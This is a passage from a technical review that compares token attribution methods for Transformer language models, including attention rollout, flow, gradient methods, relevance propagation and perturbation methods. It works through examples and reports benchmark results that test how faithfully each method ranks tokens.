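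$$\lambda_l = \frac{\lVert X^{(l)} \rVert + \lVert \text{Attn}^{(l)} \rVert - \lVert X^{(l-1)} \rVert}{2\,\lVert X^{(l)} \rVert}$$

Here $X^{(l-1)}$ contains the vectors that enter the attention block, $\text{Attn}^{(l)}$ is what attention adds, and $X^{(l)}$ is their sum. Suppose the incoming vectors have a length of 10 and attention adds something of length 1 at a right angle to them. The sum then has a length of about 10.05, so attention's share is (10.05 + 1 − 10) / 20.1, or about 5%, compared with 50% under the standard formula.

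Herasimchyk and colleagues tested ten decoders, with 3 billion to 176 billion parameters, on 256-token texts from three collections. They measured how far, on average, the predicted scores would have to move to match the actual pattern of influence, as a fraction of the text's length. The distance was 0.62 when rollout ignored residual connections, 0.60 when it gave them the standard half share, and only 0.09 when it used their measured shares. Standard rollout was therefore hardly better than ignoring residual connections.

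Their main measure of influence was the gradient. Setting each token's input vector to zero instead, one at a time, gave nearly the same results, with distances of 0.64, 0.63 and 0.10. Results were more mixed on texts of 2,048 tokens. Standard rollout was almost as good as the version with measured shares in three models with about 7 billion parameters (0.15 to 0.20 against 0.14 to 0.16), but far worse in the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B (0.74 against 0.06).

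These experiments concern the average influence of each position over many texts, not the ranking of tokens in a particular text. For half of the models, Herasimchyk and colleagues removed the content-dependent part of the attention weights and kept only the effect of position. Their results are strong evidence against standard rollout in deep decoders. They don't show whether rollout with measured shares ranks the tokens of a single text well, because a method could reproduce the average pattern perfectly and still fail to identify the word that determined the model's answer.

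Correcting for position afterwards may not be enough either. Metzger and colleagues adjusted attention flow so that tokens at different positions would get equal scores if all attention weights were equal. In GPT-2 and DialoGPT, a chat model trained on Reddit conversations, the first token still had the highest flow whatever the input. They suggested DialoGPT might have learned this from the many very short messages on Reddit. Attention sinks are a more likely explanation, since GPT-2 had the same bias and is not a Reddit chat model.

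### Does game theory favour flow?

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, gave a theoretical argument for flow. Shapley values divide a payoff among players by adding the players in every possible order and averaging how much each one contributes:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_R \left[ v(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^R) \right]$$

Here $v$ is the payoff a group of players achieves, $R$ runs over all $n!$ orders, and $P_i^R$ is the group that comes before player $i$ in order $R$. Shapley values are attractive partly because a player who never changes the payoff gets zero and two players who always contribute equally get equal shares.

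Ethayarajh and Jurafsky treated the input tokens as players and the total attention flow as the payoff. They argued that blocking one token reduces the total by exactly that token's flow and leaves the other tokens' flows unchanged. Each token's flow would then be its Shapley value. They also argued that neither raw attention weights nor rollout scores can be Shapley values, except in trivial cases.

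Metzger and colleagues found a mistake in the proof. Tokens in the same layer can compete for capacity elsewhere in the network, as the two-layer example shows. Tokens a and b both depend on the pipe between b and c, which has a capacity of 0.5. Either token alone can account for a flow of 0.5, but together they still account for only 0.5. Token c adds another 0.5 through its own pipe. The correct Shapley values are therefore 0.25 for a, 0.25 for b and 0.5 for c, not 0.5 for each. The correct values happen to equal the rollout scores in this example.

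Metzger and colleagues repair the claim that attention flows are Shapley values by calculating a separate flow for each token and defining the payoff as the sum of these flows. As they acknowledge, this makes the flows Shapley values only trivially. Any list of scores, including layer-averaged attention, meets the definition if the payoff is the sum of the scores. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's proof rules this out for attention weights only by assuming that the model redistributes a token's attention when the token is removed.

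Even a correct proof would be weak evidence of faithfulness, because the payoff is attention flow, not the model's output. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that their result holds only for this payoff, which they regard as reflecting the model's confidence. With a single query position, however, the total flow cannot reflect confidence, because the weights in each row add up to 1 and the total is therefore always 1.

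An example from Metzger and colleagues shows how much a token's flow can differ from its influence on the prediction. A sentiment model gave "John is a good killer" a 0.8% probability of being positive. Adding a smiley raised this to 58.5%, reversing the prediction. Flow still ranked "killer" highest among the ordinary tokens and gave the smiley a low score. Some individual heads directed all their flow to the smiley, but averaging over heads hid this.

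Content can also reach the output position without affecting the output as expected. Tang, Rönchen and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation*, used attention flow to study why translation models sometimes leave out a negation. They found that the errors could not be explained by a lack of information passing from the negation word to the decoder. Rollout and flow estimate how much of a token's information could have reached a position, but not how the model used it.

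### Rollout on newer decoder models

Pramanik and colleagues compared their method, HETA, with nine others on four decoders. The nine included rollout but not layer-averaged attention. For their main test, they built 2,000 paragraphs that each combined an irrelevant passage from a story summary with a science passage containing the answer to a question. Two language models marked the tokens needed for the answer, and Pramanik and colleagues kept only those that both had marked.

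They then scaled each method's scores to add up to 1 over the paragraph and calculated

$$\text{DSA} = \sum_{i \in S} s_i - \sum_{j \in D} s_j$$

where $S$ is the set of marked tokens, $D$ contains all tokens of the irrelevant passage, and $s_i$ is the score of token $i$. DSA stands for "dependent sentence attribution". A method that gives 0.10 to the marked tokens and 0.54 to the irrelevant passage gets −0.44.

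That was rollout's result on GPT-J. It scored −0.39 on Llama 3.1, −0.52 on Phi-3 and −0.41 on Qwen2.5, and ranked last among the ten methods on all four models. These results fit the expected bias, because the irrelevant passage always came first. Swapping the two passages in half of the examples would have shown how much of the result was due to position.

Rollout's negative scores may mean that it was about as good as no ranking at all, rather than misleading. In the paper's sample paragraph, the irrelevant passage has 15 words and the science passage has 13. If three of those 13 words were marked, a method that gave every word the same score would get (3 − 15) / 28 = −0.43.

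The comparison with other methods is harder to trust. DSA cannot exceed 1 if the scores are never negative and add up to 1. HETA's scores are never negative, yet Pramanik and colleagues report DSA values of 4.25 to 5.10 for it. They must have calculated at least some of the results differently from the definition they give.

They also used versions of soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency adapted to generated text. Higher scores are better on both. Rollout's results depended heavily on the dataset. On GPT-J, its comprehensiveness was only 0.25 for questions about why story characters acted as they did, but 1.91 for continuing short biographies, where only HETA did better. It also came second on the biographies with Phi-3 and Qwen2.5. On Llama 3.1 it came last, scoring −1.48 on all three datasets.

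## How do gradient and perturbation methods rank tokens?

Gradient and perturbation methods score tokens by how a chosen output, such as the probability of "is" as the next word, responds when a token's input vector changes or the token is removed. Layer-averaged attention, rollout and flow instead give a token the same score whichever output one wants to explain. Many gradient and perturbation scores can be negative, which separates tokens that supported the output from tokens that worked against it. These methods require more computation than the attention-based ones, and they can give opposite results for the same token because each measures a different kind of influence.

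### Gradients

Let $f$ be the output to explain. Researchers often choose the logit, the score that a class or a next word has before the final softmax. After the normal forward pass, a backward pass works from $f$ back to the input and calculates how quickly $f$ would change with each entry $x_{ik}$ of each token's input vector. One backward pass covers every token. The simplest score is the squared size of a token's gradient:

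$$s_i = \sum_k \left( \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ik}} \right)^2$$

*Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses the squared gradient norm, which ranks tokens in the same order as the gradient norm.

Averaged attention measures how much attention a position received, while the gradient norm measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in the token's vector. The gradient for "superb" describes what would happen if its vector moved slightly, but usually no token has the resulting vector. The norm also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the change would raise or lower the output.

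Multiplying the gradient by the input vector adds a sign:

$$s_i = \sum_k x_{ik} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ik}}$$

If $f$ were a linear function of the input, this sum would equal the drop in $f$ when the token's vector is set to zero. In a deep network, it only estimates that drop from the slope at the actual input. Zhang and colleagues square each product before adding, which removes the sign again. A token whose products are +3 and −3 then scores 18 instead of 0. Two papers that both report "input times gradient" may therefore rank tokens by different quantities, and Zaman and Belinkov's translation test showed how much such a choice can matter.

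### Saturation and integrated gradients

A gradient can be zero even though the input determined the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

A function that rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat is saturated at $x = 2$. The gradient there is 0, and so is input times gradient, even though changing $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Similarly, one more word of praise in a glowing review may make no difference to some part of the network, and every word of praise then gets a gradient near zero through that part.

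Saturation of the final probability is less of a problem for ranking tokens. If a two-class model gives "positive" a probability of 0.999, the gradients of that probability are about 250 times smaller than at 0.5 with the same logit gradients. But they shrink by the same factor for every token, so the order stays the same. The order changes when saturation happens inside the network and affects some tokens more than others.

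Integrated gradients, the method Sundararajan and colleagues propose, compares the input with a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of information. It averages the gradients along the straight line between the two and multiplies by the distance:

$$s_i = \sum_k (x_{ik} - x'_{ik}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{ik}} \, d\alpha$$

In the example with a baseline of 0, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

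A program approximates the integral using evenly spaced points. In this example, five points give 0.8 and 25 give 0.96. Each point requires a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to get within 5% of the correct total, but a translation system needed 100 to 1,000.

Users can tell whether they have taken enough points by checking whether the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. Layer-averaged attention scores always add up to 1, regardless of the output.

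The weak point is the baseline. A black picture is a natural choice for images. Sundararajan and colleagues use vectors of zeros for text, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, though they acknowledge that zeros don't correspond to any valid text. A baseline made of real words has problems too. Zhang and colleagues point out that randomly shuffled words may make no grammatical sense. Also, any token that is identical in the input and the baseline scores exactly 0, so if the baseline replaced every word with a full stop, the full stops already in the text would get no credit, however the model used them.

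Integrated gradients can still identify influential words that a reader would not expect. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a model that sorted questions by the type of answer they need. They found that "charles" counted towards a yes-or-no answer in a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley. An explanation chosen because it seemed plausible would have highlighted "did" at the start of the question.

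### Noise

In deep networks, gradients can change erratically between nearly identical inputs. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input vectors several times and averages the resulting gradients. Each noisy copy requires another forward and backward pass.

Zhang and colleagues average over similar texts instead. In their example, the plain gradient may miss the memory size in a description of a computer. Their method raises its score if memory size had high gradients in descriptions of other computers. They argue that this does not harm faithfulness, because the model learned from the same collection of texts. This argument is not very convincing, since the ranking then partly describes what the model did with other inputs.

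### Weighting attention by its gradient

Gradients can also supply the signed factor that attention weights lack. In the earlier one-layer example, we turned each token's attention weight into a contribution by multiplying it by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. This gives +0.60 for "key" and −0.50 for "cabinets" when the output is "is", and −0.30 and +0.75 when it is "are".

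Chefer and colleagues extended this idea to all layers in 2021. A simpler version from the same group, which Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, describe, computes one matrix for each layer $l$:

$$\bar{A}^{(l)} = I + \frac{1}{H} \sum_h \left( \nabla A^{(l,h)} \odot A^{(l,h)} \right)^+$$

Here $A^{(l,h)}$ contains the attention weights of head $h$, $\nabla A^{(l,h)}$ contains the gradients of the output with respect to them, and $^+$ sets negative products to zero. The method then multiplies the matrices of all layers, as rollout does. The original version replaces the attention weights in this formula with relevance scores, which come from a separate calculation that passes the output back through the network.

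Both versions score tokens for a chosen target, so they can rank them differently for "is" and "are". Neither shows which tokens count against the target, because both set negative products to zero. This gives "cabinets" the same score for "is" as a word that had no effect. Chefer and colleagues discard the negative values to keep only the evidence in favour of the chosen class.

When the weighted attention entries are much smaller than 1, paths with several attention steps add little, and the product of the matrices is close to $I$ plus the sum of the weighted attention matrices. The method then behaves much like an average over layers, with each attention weight scaled by its effect on the output.

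In *AttCAT* (2022), Qiang, Pan and colleagues multiply a token's attention weight in each layer by the product of the vector at its position and the gradient for that vector. They average the results over heads and sum them over layers, keeping the sign. They report that summing worked better than combining the layers by rollout. Like layer-averaged attention, however, their method ignores the mixing of tokens in higher layers.

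They also propose a test of whether a method has a target. The test measures the correlation between the method's token rankings for different classes. These rankings should differ if the method can identify which words support which class. Layer-averaged attention would get the worst possible result, a correlation of 1.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn until it reaches the tokens. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the underlying principle as conservation: in every layer, the shares should add up to the logit. For a layer in which input $i$ adds $z_{ij}$ to unit $j$, the basic rule is

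$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj} + \varepsilon}\, R_j$$

where $R_j$ is the relevance that unit $j$ has received and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If two inputs add 3 and −1 to a unit, and the unit has a relevance of 2, they receive 3 and −1.

The rule becomes unstable when large contributions cancel out. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 1 and its inputs contribute 3 and −2.9, which add up to 0.1. The inputs then receive relevances of about 30 and −29, which still add up to 1 but could be far larger than every other score.

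Attention needs additional rules because it multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and both depend on the input. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention heads and layer normalization as the main reasons for unreliable gradient explanations. Its method, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all relevance through the value vectors, so a token gets no credit for its effect on those weights. In the one-layer example, CP-LRP gives the same signed scores of +0.60 and −0.50 for "is".

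AttnLRP, a method by Achtibat and colleagues, splits the relevance of each product of an attention weight and a value vector equally between the two. It then passes the attention weight's share back through softmax to the queries and keys. The calculation takes about as long as one ordinary backward pass. A version that saves memory needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

They compared methods on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 by symmetric relevance gain, the area between the two removal curves. Higher is better.

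| Method | Film reviews | Next word on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.25 | −2.22 |
| Input times gradient | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| AtMan | −0.20 | 3.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

Input times gradient was hardly better than chance. Weighting attention by gradients helped much more, moving rollout from worse than random to second place on Wikipedia. AttnLRP came first on both tasks, in a comparison by its own developers.

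### Do the propagation rules matter?

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that AttnLRP's scores can depend on how a programmer writes a formula. In $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$, for example, the scores depend on which multiplication the model does first. If it computes $(2 \times 3) \times 4$, the 4 receives half of the 24 and the other two numbers share the rest, so the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it computes $2 \times (3 \times 4)$, they are 12, 6 and 6. Both versions compute the same function with the same gradients, and in both, setting any one of the numbers to zero lowers the result by 24.

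They also trained small attention models without softmax to recognize handwritten digits, and computed the same function with its two multiplications grouped in different ways. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of 0.79, while integrated gradients gave identical scores. A standard Transformer applies softmax between the two multiplications, which prevents this regrouping, so the experiment doesn't show that the problem would occur in this form in BERT or Llama.

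You et al. then tested BERT by removing one token at a time. On short film-review sentences, CP-LRP's scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the effect of removal, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP. On long reviews, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.25. Integrated gradients had correlations of −0.05 on the short sentences and 0.00 on the long reviews. Those low figures may be partly due to scaling each text's scores to add up to 1, because dividing signed scores by a negative total reverses their order.

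CP-LRP's advantage came mainly from skipping softmax in the middle and later layers. When all positions have the same attention score, softmax still gives them equal weights. AttnLRP may then spread relevance over these tokens even though removing any one of them would change almost nothing.

CP-LRP led on short sentences but was behind AttnLRP on Llama 2. In a test of finding the answer to a question with Mixtral 8x7b, CP-LRP's top token was right 50% of the time, against 96% for AttnLRP. The best rules seem to depend on the model and the test.

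According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, early versions of LRP for Transformers covered the attention blocks but not the feed-forward blocks. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that existing versions ignore information about token positions and so lose part of the relevance they are supposed to conserve.

### Explaining a choice between two outputs

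The target can also be a difference between two outputs. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines why a model wrote a wrong token instead of a right one. It subtracts the right token's logit from the wrong token's and uses AttnLRP to trace the difference back to the input.

Suppose the model in the "key" and "cabinets" example wrongly prefers "are" to "is". "Key" contributes −0.30 − 0.60 = −0.90 to the score for "are" minus the score for "is", and "cabinets" contributes 0.75 − (−0.50) = 1.25. "Cabinets" therefore caused the error, although "key" offset most of that contribution.

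Tan and colleagues applied the method to failures in mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step agent tasks. The agent tasks averaged 12,374 input tokens, so removing tokens one at a time would have taken over 12,000 runs per case, while their method needs one backward pass to score them. They found the method informative for some failures but not all. It also requires a clear alternative token that would have put the model back on the right path, and they could identify one in only 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark.

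### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

Perturbation methods need no gradients. The simplest, leave-one-out, removes one token and measures the change:

$$\text{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Removing each of $n$ tokens in turn takes $n$ forward passes in addition to the original one. The runs are independent, so a computer can process many at once. Each score is signed and measures how a specific output changes when the token is removed, while averaged attention gives only indirect evidence of that change.

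Scoring each input by the effect of removing it misses redundancy, such as two sentences that both state the answer. For example, if $f = \max(a, b)$ and $a = b = 1$, removing $a$ leaves $\max(0, 1) = 1$, so $a$ scores 0, and so does $b$.

Shapley values solve this by averaging each token's contribution over all orders of adding the tokens. If $a$ comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and $b$ then adds nothing. If $b$ comes first, the reverse happens. Each token therefore scores 0.5, and the scores add up to the output.

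The methods disagree in another way when an output depends on two inputs together. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $\min(a, b)$ with $a = 1$ and $b = 3$.

| Method | $\max(a,b)$ with $a = b = 1$ | $\min(a,b)$ with $a = 1$, $b = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | No unique answer | 1 and 0 |

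In the second case, leave-one-out gives each input full credit, because removing either one brings the output to 0. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $a$, because $a$ is the smaller value along the whole path from the baseline to the input. In the first case, the two values are equal along the whole path, so the gradient has no unique value. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the answers from integrated gradients and Shapley values somewhat subjective.

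Leave-one-out is the right method for testing whether deleting one sentence would change an answer, where a Shapley value of 0.5 would be misleading, but Shapley values are better for finding every passage that could have produced the answer. Averaged attention may also find both passages, because identical sentences tend to have similar keys and therefore receive similar attention, apart from the effect of their positions. However, it doesn't show whether either passage affected the output.

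You et al. also measured how well each method separated important from unimportant tokens by removing tokens cumulatively. On short sentences, leave-one-out scored 0.78 and AttnLRP 0.83. On long reviews, leave-one-out scored only 3.14 and AttnLRP 6.36. A likely reason is that long reviews repeat their verdict, so no single word matters much. This also weakens the case for treating leave-one-out as the standard other methods should match.

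Exact Shapley values are rarely practical to compute. A document with 20 sentences has 2²⁰ combinations of kept and removed sentences, or just over a million. One can instead sample some of the orders in which to remove sentences, but each order takes about as many model runs as there are sentences. Sundararajan and colleagues also suspect that some combinations look so unlike the training data that they distort the scores.

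### Surrogate models

LIME, which produced the scores that Lopardo and colleagues analysed, runs the model on a sample of ablated texts and fits a linear surrogate model to the results:

$$\hat{f}(z) = w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if token $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing, and the fitted weight $w_i$ is the token's score. KernelSHAP is a version of LIME whose settings make these weights approximate Shapley values.

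For $\max(a, b)$ there are four possible ablations, with outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 1. An ordinary least-squares fit gives $w_0 = 0.25$ and a weight of 0.5 for each input, so both inputs affect the surrogate model's prediction. But the model predicts 1.25 when both are present and 0.75 when only one is, while the true output is 1 in each case. A sum of separate scores can't represent "either one is enough". The size of these errors shows how far one can trust the scores, and averaged attention has no comparable measure.

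The amount of computation depends on how many ablations the fit needs. Achtibat and colleagues used 2,000 per image for KernelSHAP, with each image divided into about 100 regions. They left KernelSHAP out of their language-model experiments because it would have taken too much computation.

ContextCite (Cohen-Wang and others, 2024) reduces the number of model runs by scoring whole sentences and fitting a sparse surrogate model, in which most weights are zero. It assumes that only a few sentences matter for any given answer. Pramanik and colleagues, who developed the competing method HETA, object that ContextCite is sensitive to redundancy and can't score single tokens for a particular next word. The first objection applies to any method that sums separate scores, including HETA.

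### Changing attention instead of the text

AtMan reduces the attention to one token at a time without changing the text. Before softmax, it multiplies every score for that token's key by $1 - p$, where $p$ is a suppression factor between 0 and 1, and then measures how the output changes. This takes one forward pass per token. Like averaged attention, AtMan considers how much other positions attend to a token, and like leave-one-out, it ranks the token by its effect on the output.

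If three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first has an attention weight of 0.67. Suppression with $p = 0.9$ lowers its score to 0.2 and its weight to 0.25. But under the formula as Achtibat and colleagues give it, suppression raises negative scores. If the first score were −2, it would rise to −0.2, and the attention weight would increase from 0.04 to 0.18. Even $p = 1$ does not block a token, because softmax turns a score of 0 into a positive weight.

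The best value of $p$ varies with the model and dataset, so users have to tune it. In the experiments by Achtibat and colleagues, AtMan was good at finding the answer in a passage, with its top token right 86% of the time for Mixtral and 88% for Flan-T5-XL. On film reviews with Llama 2, it did worse than a random ranking. Suppressing one phrase may have little effect on the verdict of a review, which can depend on many phrases, whereas an answer often depends on just one. For images, AtMan also suppresses regions that resemble the chosen one, which is a sensible way to handle redundancy.

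### Second-order and probabilistic attribution

Two methods from 2026 try to correct weaknesses of gradients and of simple removal.

HETA adds second derivatives, which measure curvature, or how quickly the slope itself changes. Its score for token $i$ is

$$s_i = M_i \,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

where $M_i$ is based on attention rollout and the lengths of the value vectors, $S_i$ is the curvature for the token's input vector, and $I_i$ is how much the predicted probabilities change when one masks the token. Pramanik and colleagues set both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to 0.5.

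Curvature helps at a peak or a trough, where the slope is zero but any move changes the output. It does not solve saturation, the problem that motivates Pramanik and colleagues. In Sundararajan and colleagues' example, the function is flat at $x = 2$, so slope and curvature are both 0. In Pramanik and colleagues' own example, $\log(1 + e^z)$ for very negative $z$, both are close to zero, at about 0.00005 when $z = -10$.

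The curvature term is also computed for each token separately. For $f = a \times b$, where the inputs matter only in combination, the second derivative with respect to either one alone is zero. In both cases, only the masking term $I_i$, which is based on an old idea, would reveal the influence.

HETA also requires more computation than leave-one-out, because it both masks every token and calculates curvature. Pramanik and colleagues acknowledge that it is slower, uses more memory and is less efficient on long texts. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, they calculated the second derivatives in only the last six layers.

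Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, address the unnatural text that removal leaves behind. Instead of deleting a token, they average over everything that could have stood in its place:

$$A_i = \log \frac{p(r \mid x)}{\sum_t p(t \mid x_{\setminus i})\; p(r \mid x_{i \to t})}$$

Here $r$ is the model's response, $t$ runs over the whole vocabulary, $p(t \mid x_{\setminus i})$ is the probability the model assigns to $t$ at position $i$ given the rest of the prompt, and $x_{i \to t}$ is the prompt with $t$ in place of token $i$. Likely replacements get the most weight, so the original prompt is compared mostly with sensible texts.

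Suppose the response has a probability of 0.6 with the original token and 0.1 with any other. If the rest of the prompt makes the original token 10% likely, the average probability of the response is 0.15 and the token's score is $\log(0.6/0.15) = 1.39$. If the token is 95% likely, the average is 0.575 and the score is 0.04. The method measures the new information a token brings, so a token that the model could have guessed from its context scores close to zero, even if replacing it would make the response much less likely.

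A negative score means that the response would have been more likely, on average, with other tokens in that position. A small Llama model gave a muddled response to a prompt that introduced a text with the word "Passage". The second half of that word, "age", had a negative score, and the model preferred an ending that would turn the word into something like "Sentence". When Shilpika and colleagues changed "Passage" to "Sentence", the model answered correctly and coherently. Averaged attention could have shown at most that the model attended to "age", not that the token was harming the response.

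The obstacle is the number of runs the full sum needs, which is one for every vocabulary entry at every position. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a prompt of 30 tokens, that is 1.5 million runs. Shilpika and colleagues tested seven short prompts on eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, which is enough to show how the score behaves but not how faithful its rankings are.

### The three families compared

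The table shows the number of passes needed for a text of $n$ tokens and one chosen output. Gradient-weighted attention and relevance propagation are in the gradient row because they need a backward pass.

| Family | Signal | Sign | Target | Passes | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-based | Attention weights, averaged or traced through layers | No | Only the query position | 1 forward | High scores for attention sinks and for tokens that opposed the output |
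| Gradient-based | Slope of the output, or shares of it passed back to the input | Yes, unless the method squares or drops negative values | Yes | 1 forward and 1 backward; usually 20 to 300 of each for integrated gradients | Noise, saturation, and dependence on the baseline or propagation rules |
| Perturbation-based | Change in the output after removing, replacing or suppressing tokens | Usually | Yes | About $n$ for leave-one-out and AtMan; from dozens to thousands for surrogate models; $2^n$ for exact Shapley values | Missed redundancy in one-at-a-time methods, and unfamiliar ablated texts |

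## When has layer-averaged attention ranked tokens faithfully?

Layer-averaged attention has been nearly as faithful as the best competing method when a model takes a short answer from a passage. It has done only about half as well when a model completes a fact from memory. On film reviews, it came first with one model but far behind the best method with another. Few studies test the average itself, because many use last-layer attention or rollout as their only attention baseline.

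### A comparison on six models

The most detailed comparison comes from Jantsch and colleagues, who tested nine attribution methods and a random ranking on six decoders. The smallest was GPT-2 Large and the largest was Qwen2.5, with 32 billion parameters. There were three tasks:

- **Known 1000** asks the model to complete short factual statements such as "Audible.com is owned by". Jantsch and colleagues kept only statements that the model completed correctly.
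- **SQuAD 2.0** asks questions about a passage. They kept only answerable questions with answers of one or two words.
- **IMDb** asks whether a film review is positive or negative. They used 500 reviews of each kind, with 200 to 500 characters each.

Each method ranked the input tokens by their importance for the correct answer token. Jantsch and colleagues then zeroed the tokens' input vectors in rank order and calculated the total score described earlier (recovery minus disruption), where higher is better.

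Their own method, Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP), starts with the vector whose dot product with the model's final vector gives the correct token's logit. LTP passes this target vector down through the layers, using the attention weights and activations saved from the forward pass. At each block, it computes how the block's input would have to change to raise the logit. Half of the result comes from the content that the block moves, such as value vectors, and half from the parts that control the movement, such as queries and keys. This gives each input position a target vector, and a token's score is the dot product of that vector with the token's input vector. For example, a target vector of (2, −1) and an input vector of (0.5, 0.4) give a score of 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. Scores can be positive or negative and are specific to the target token, and computing them takes one forward and one backward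 pass.

The table shows the total scores for the average, LTP and some of the other methods.

| Task and model | Random | Average | Last layer | Rollout | Integrated gradients | LTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.8 | 72.4 | 60.1 | 28.9 | 61.6 | 74.8 |
| SQuAD, Llama-2-7B | 1.3 | 27.9 | 23.1 | 4.7 | 16.2 | 32.4 |
| SQuAD, Mistral-7B | 0.1 | 55.2 | 53.1 | 28.9 | 47.3 | 62.9 |
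| SQuAD, Qwen3-4B | 1.1 | 79.9 | 46.4 | 22.3 | 8.6 | 81.9 |
| Known 1000, Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6 | 19.2 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 14.6 | 28.1 |
| Known 1000, Llama-2-7B | 7.5 | 19.1 | 22.3 | 0.7 | 13.7 | 28.8 |
| Known 1000, Mistral-7B | 6.7 | 23.7 | 22.6 | 0.7 | 28.4 | 36.1 |
| Known 1000, Qwen3-4B | 8.1 | 12.9 | 14.8 | −3.5 | 8.6 | 15.8 |
| Known 1000, Qwen2.5-32B | 9.8 | 21.0 | 21.6 | −8.3 | 9.1 | 31.0 |
| Known 1000, GPT-2 Large | 7.9 | 12.1 | 11.1 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 18.2 |
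| IMDb, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 7.1 | 11.1 | 30.2 |
| IMDb, Llama-2-7B | −1.2 | 31.9 | 1.1 | −27.8 | 15.9 | 26.3 |

The average beat the random ranking in all twelve rows and integrated gradients in eleven. It also beat rollout in all twelve, which clearly answers the question that rollout's original tests left open. On Known 1000, rollout did worse than chance with every model, as expected from its bias towards early tokens in decoders.

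Totals are hard to compare across models because zeroing tokens degrades some models' performance much more than others'. On SQuAD, even LTP reached only 32.4 with Llama 2. A fairer measure divides the average's lead over the random ranking by LTP's lead. On Known 1000 with Llama 3.1, the average beat the random ranking by 10.7 points and LTP by 19.5, so the average achieved 55% of LTP's lead.

On SQuAD, this share was between 86% and 97%, and the average ranked second of the nine methods with all four models. With Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, the average was slightly better than LTP at finding the tokens whose removal did the most damage. LTP was slightly ahead overall with these two models because it did better on recovery, where only the top-ranked tokens remain.

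On Known 1000, the share was between 40% and 61%. Layer-averaged attention still came third or fourth with every model, so most of the other methods did no better.

On IMDb, it was 35% with Llama 3.1 and 120% with Llama 2. Jantsch and colleagues describe LTP as consistently the most faithful method in their Llama 2 results, but the average was the best method tested on IMDb. Another exception is Known 1000 with Qwen3, where DePass scored 20.5 and LTP 15.8.

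### Is the last layer enough?

Using only the last layer is simpler than averaging and worked about as well on Known 1000. The last layer did better with four models and the average with two, by at most 3.2 points.

On SQuAD, the average did better with all four models, by only 2.2 points with Mistral but by 33.5 with Qwen3. This is probably because, before the final layer, the model has often already copied the answer from the passage to the last position. Attending to the answer in the passage is then less useful in the final layer, while an average still includes the earlier layers that did so. Jantsch and colleagues did not test this explanation, but scoring each layer separately could test it.

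Last-layer attention and layer-averaged attention scored almost the same on IMDb with Llama 3.1 (11.9 and 11.5), but very differently with Llama 2 (1.1 and 31.9). The last layer is therefore an unreliable substitute for the average.

*Noiser* (2025) compares ten methods on LongRA, a word-prediction benchmark, including last-layer attention and rollout but not layer-averaged attention. Over six models, last-layer attention had a mean faithfulness score of 0.47 and rollout 0.48, while occlusion, which masks tokens and measures the effect, scored 3.01. These results suggest that last-layer attention and rollout are poor methods for this benchmark, but they provide little evidence about layer-averaged attention, which could have scored much higher or about the same.

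The LongRA figures also need checking. For eight of the ten methods, the scores for the Gemma models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters match to four decimal places. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, and one column may contain figures copied from the other.

### Did the test favour the average?

Jantsch and colleagues made several choices that probably helped the average, or at least spared it some of its usual errors.

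The experiments excluded special tokens on Known 1000 and, on the other two tasks, ranked and zeroed only tokens within the passage or review, so the start token was never ranked. Averaging attention over a whole prompt and taking the top-ranked tokens would give a much less useful result.

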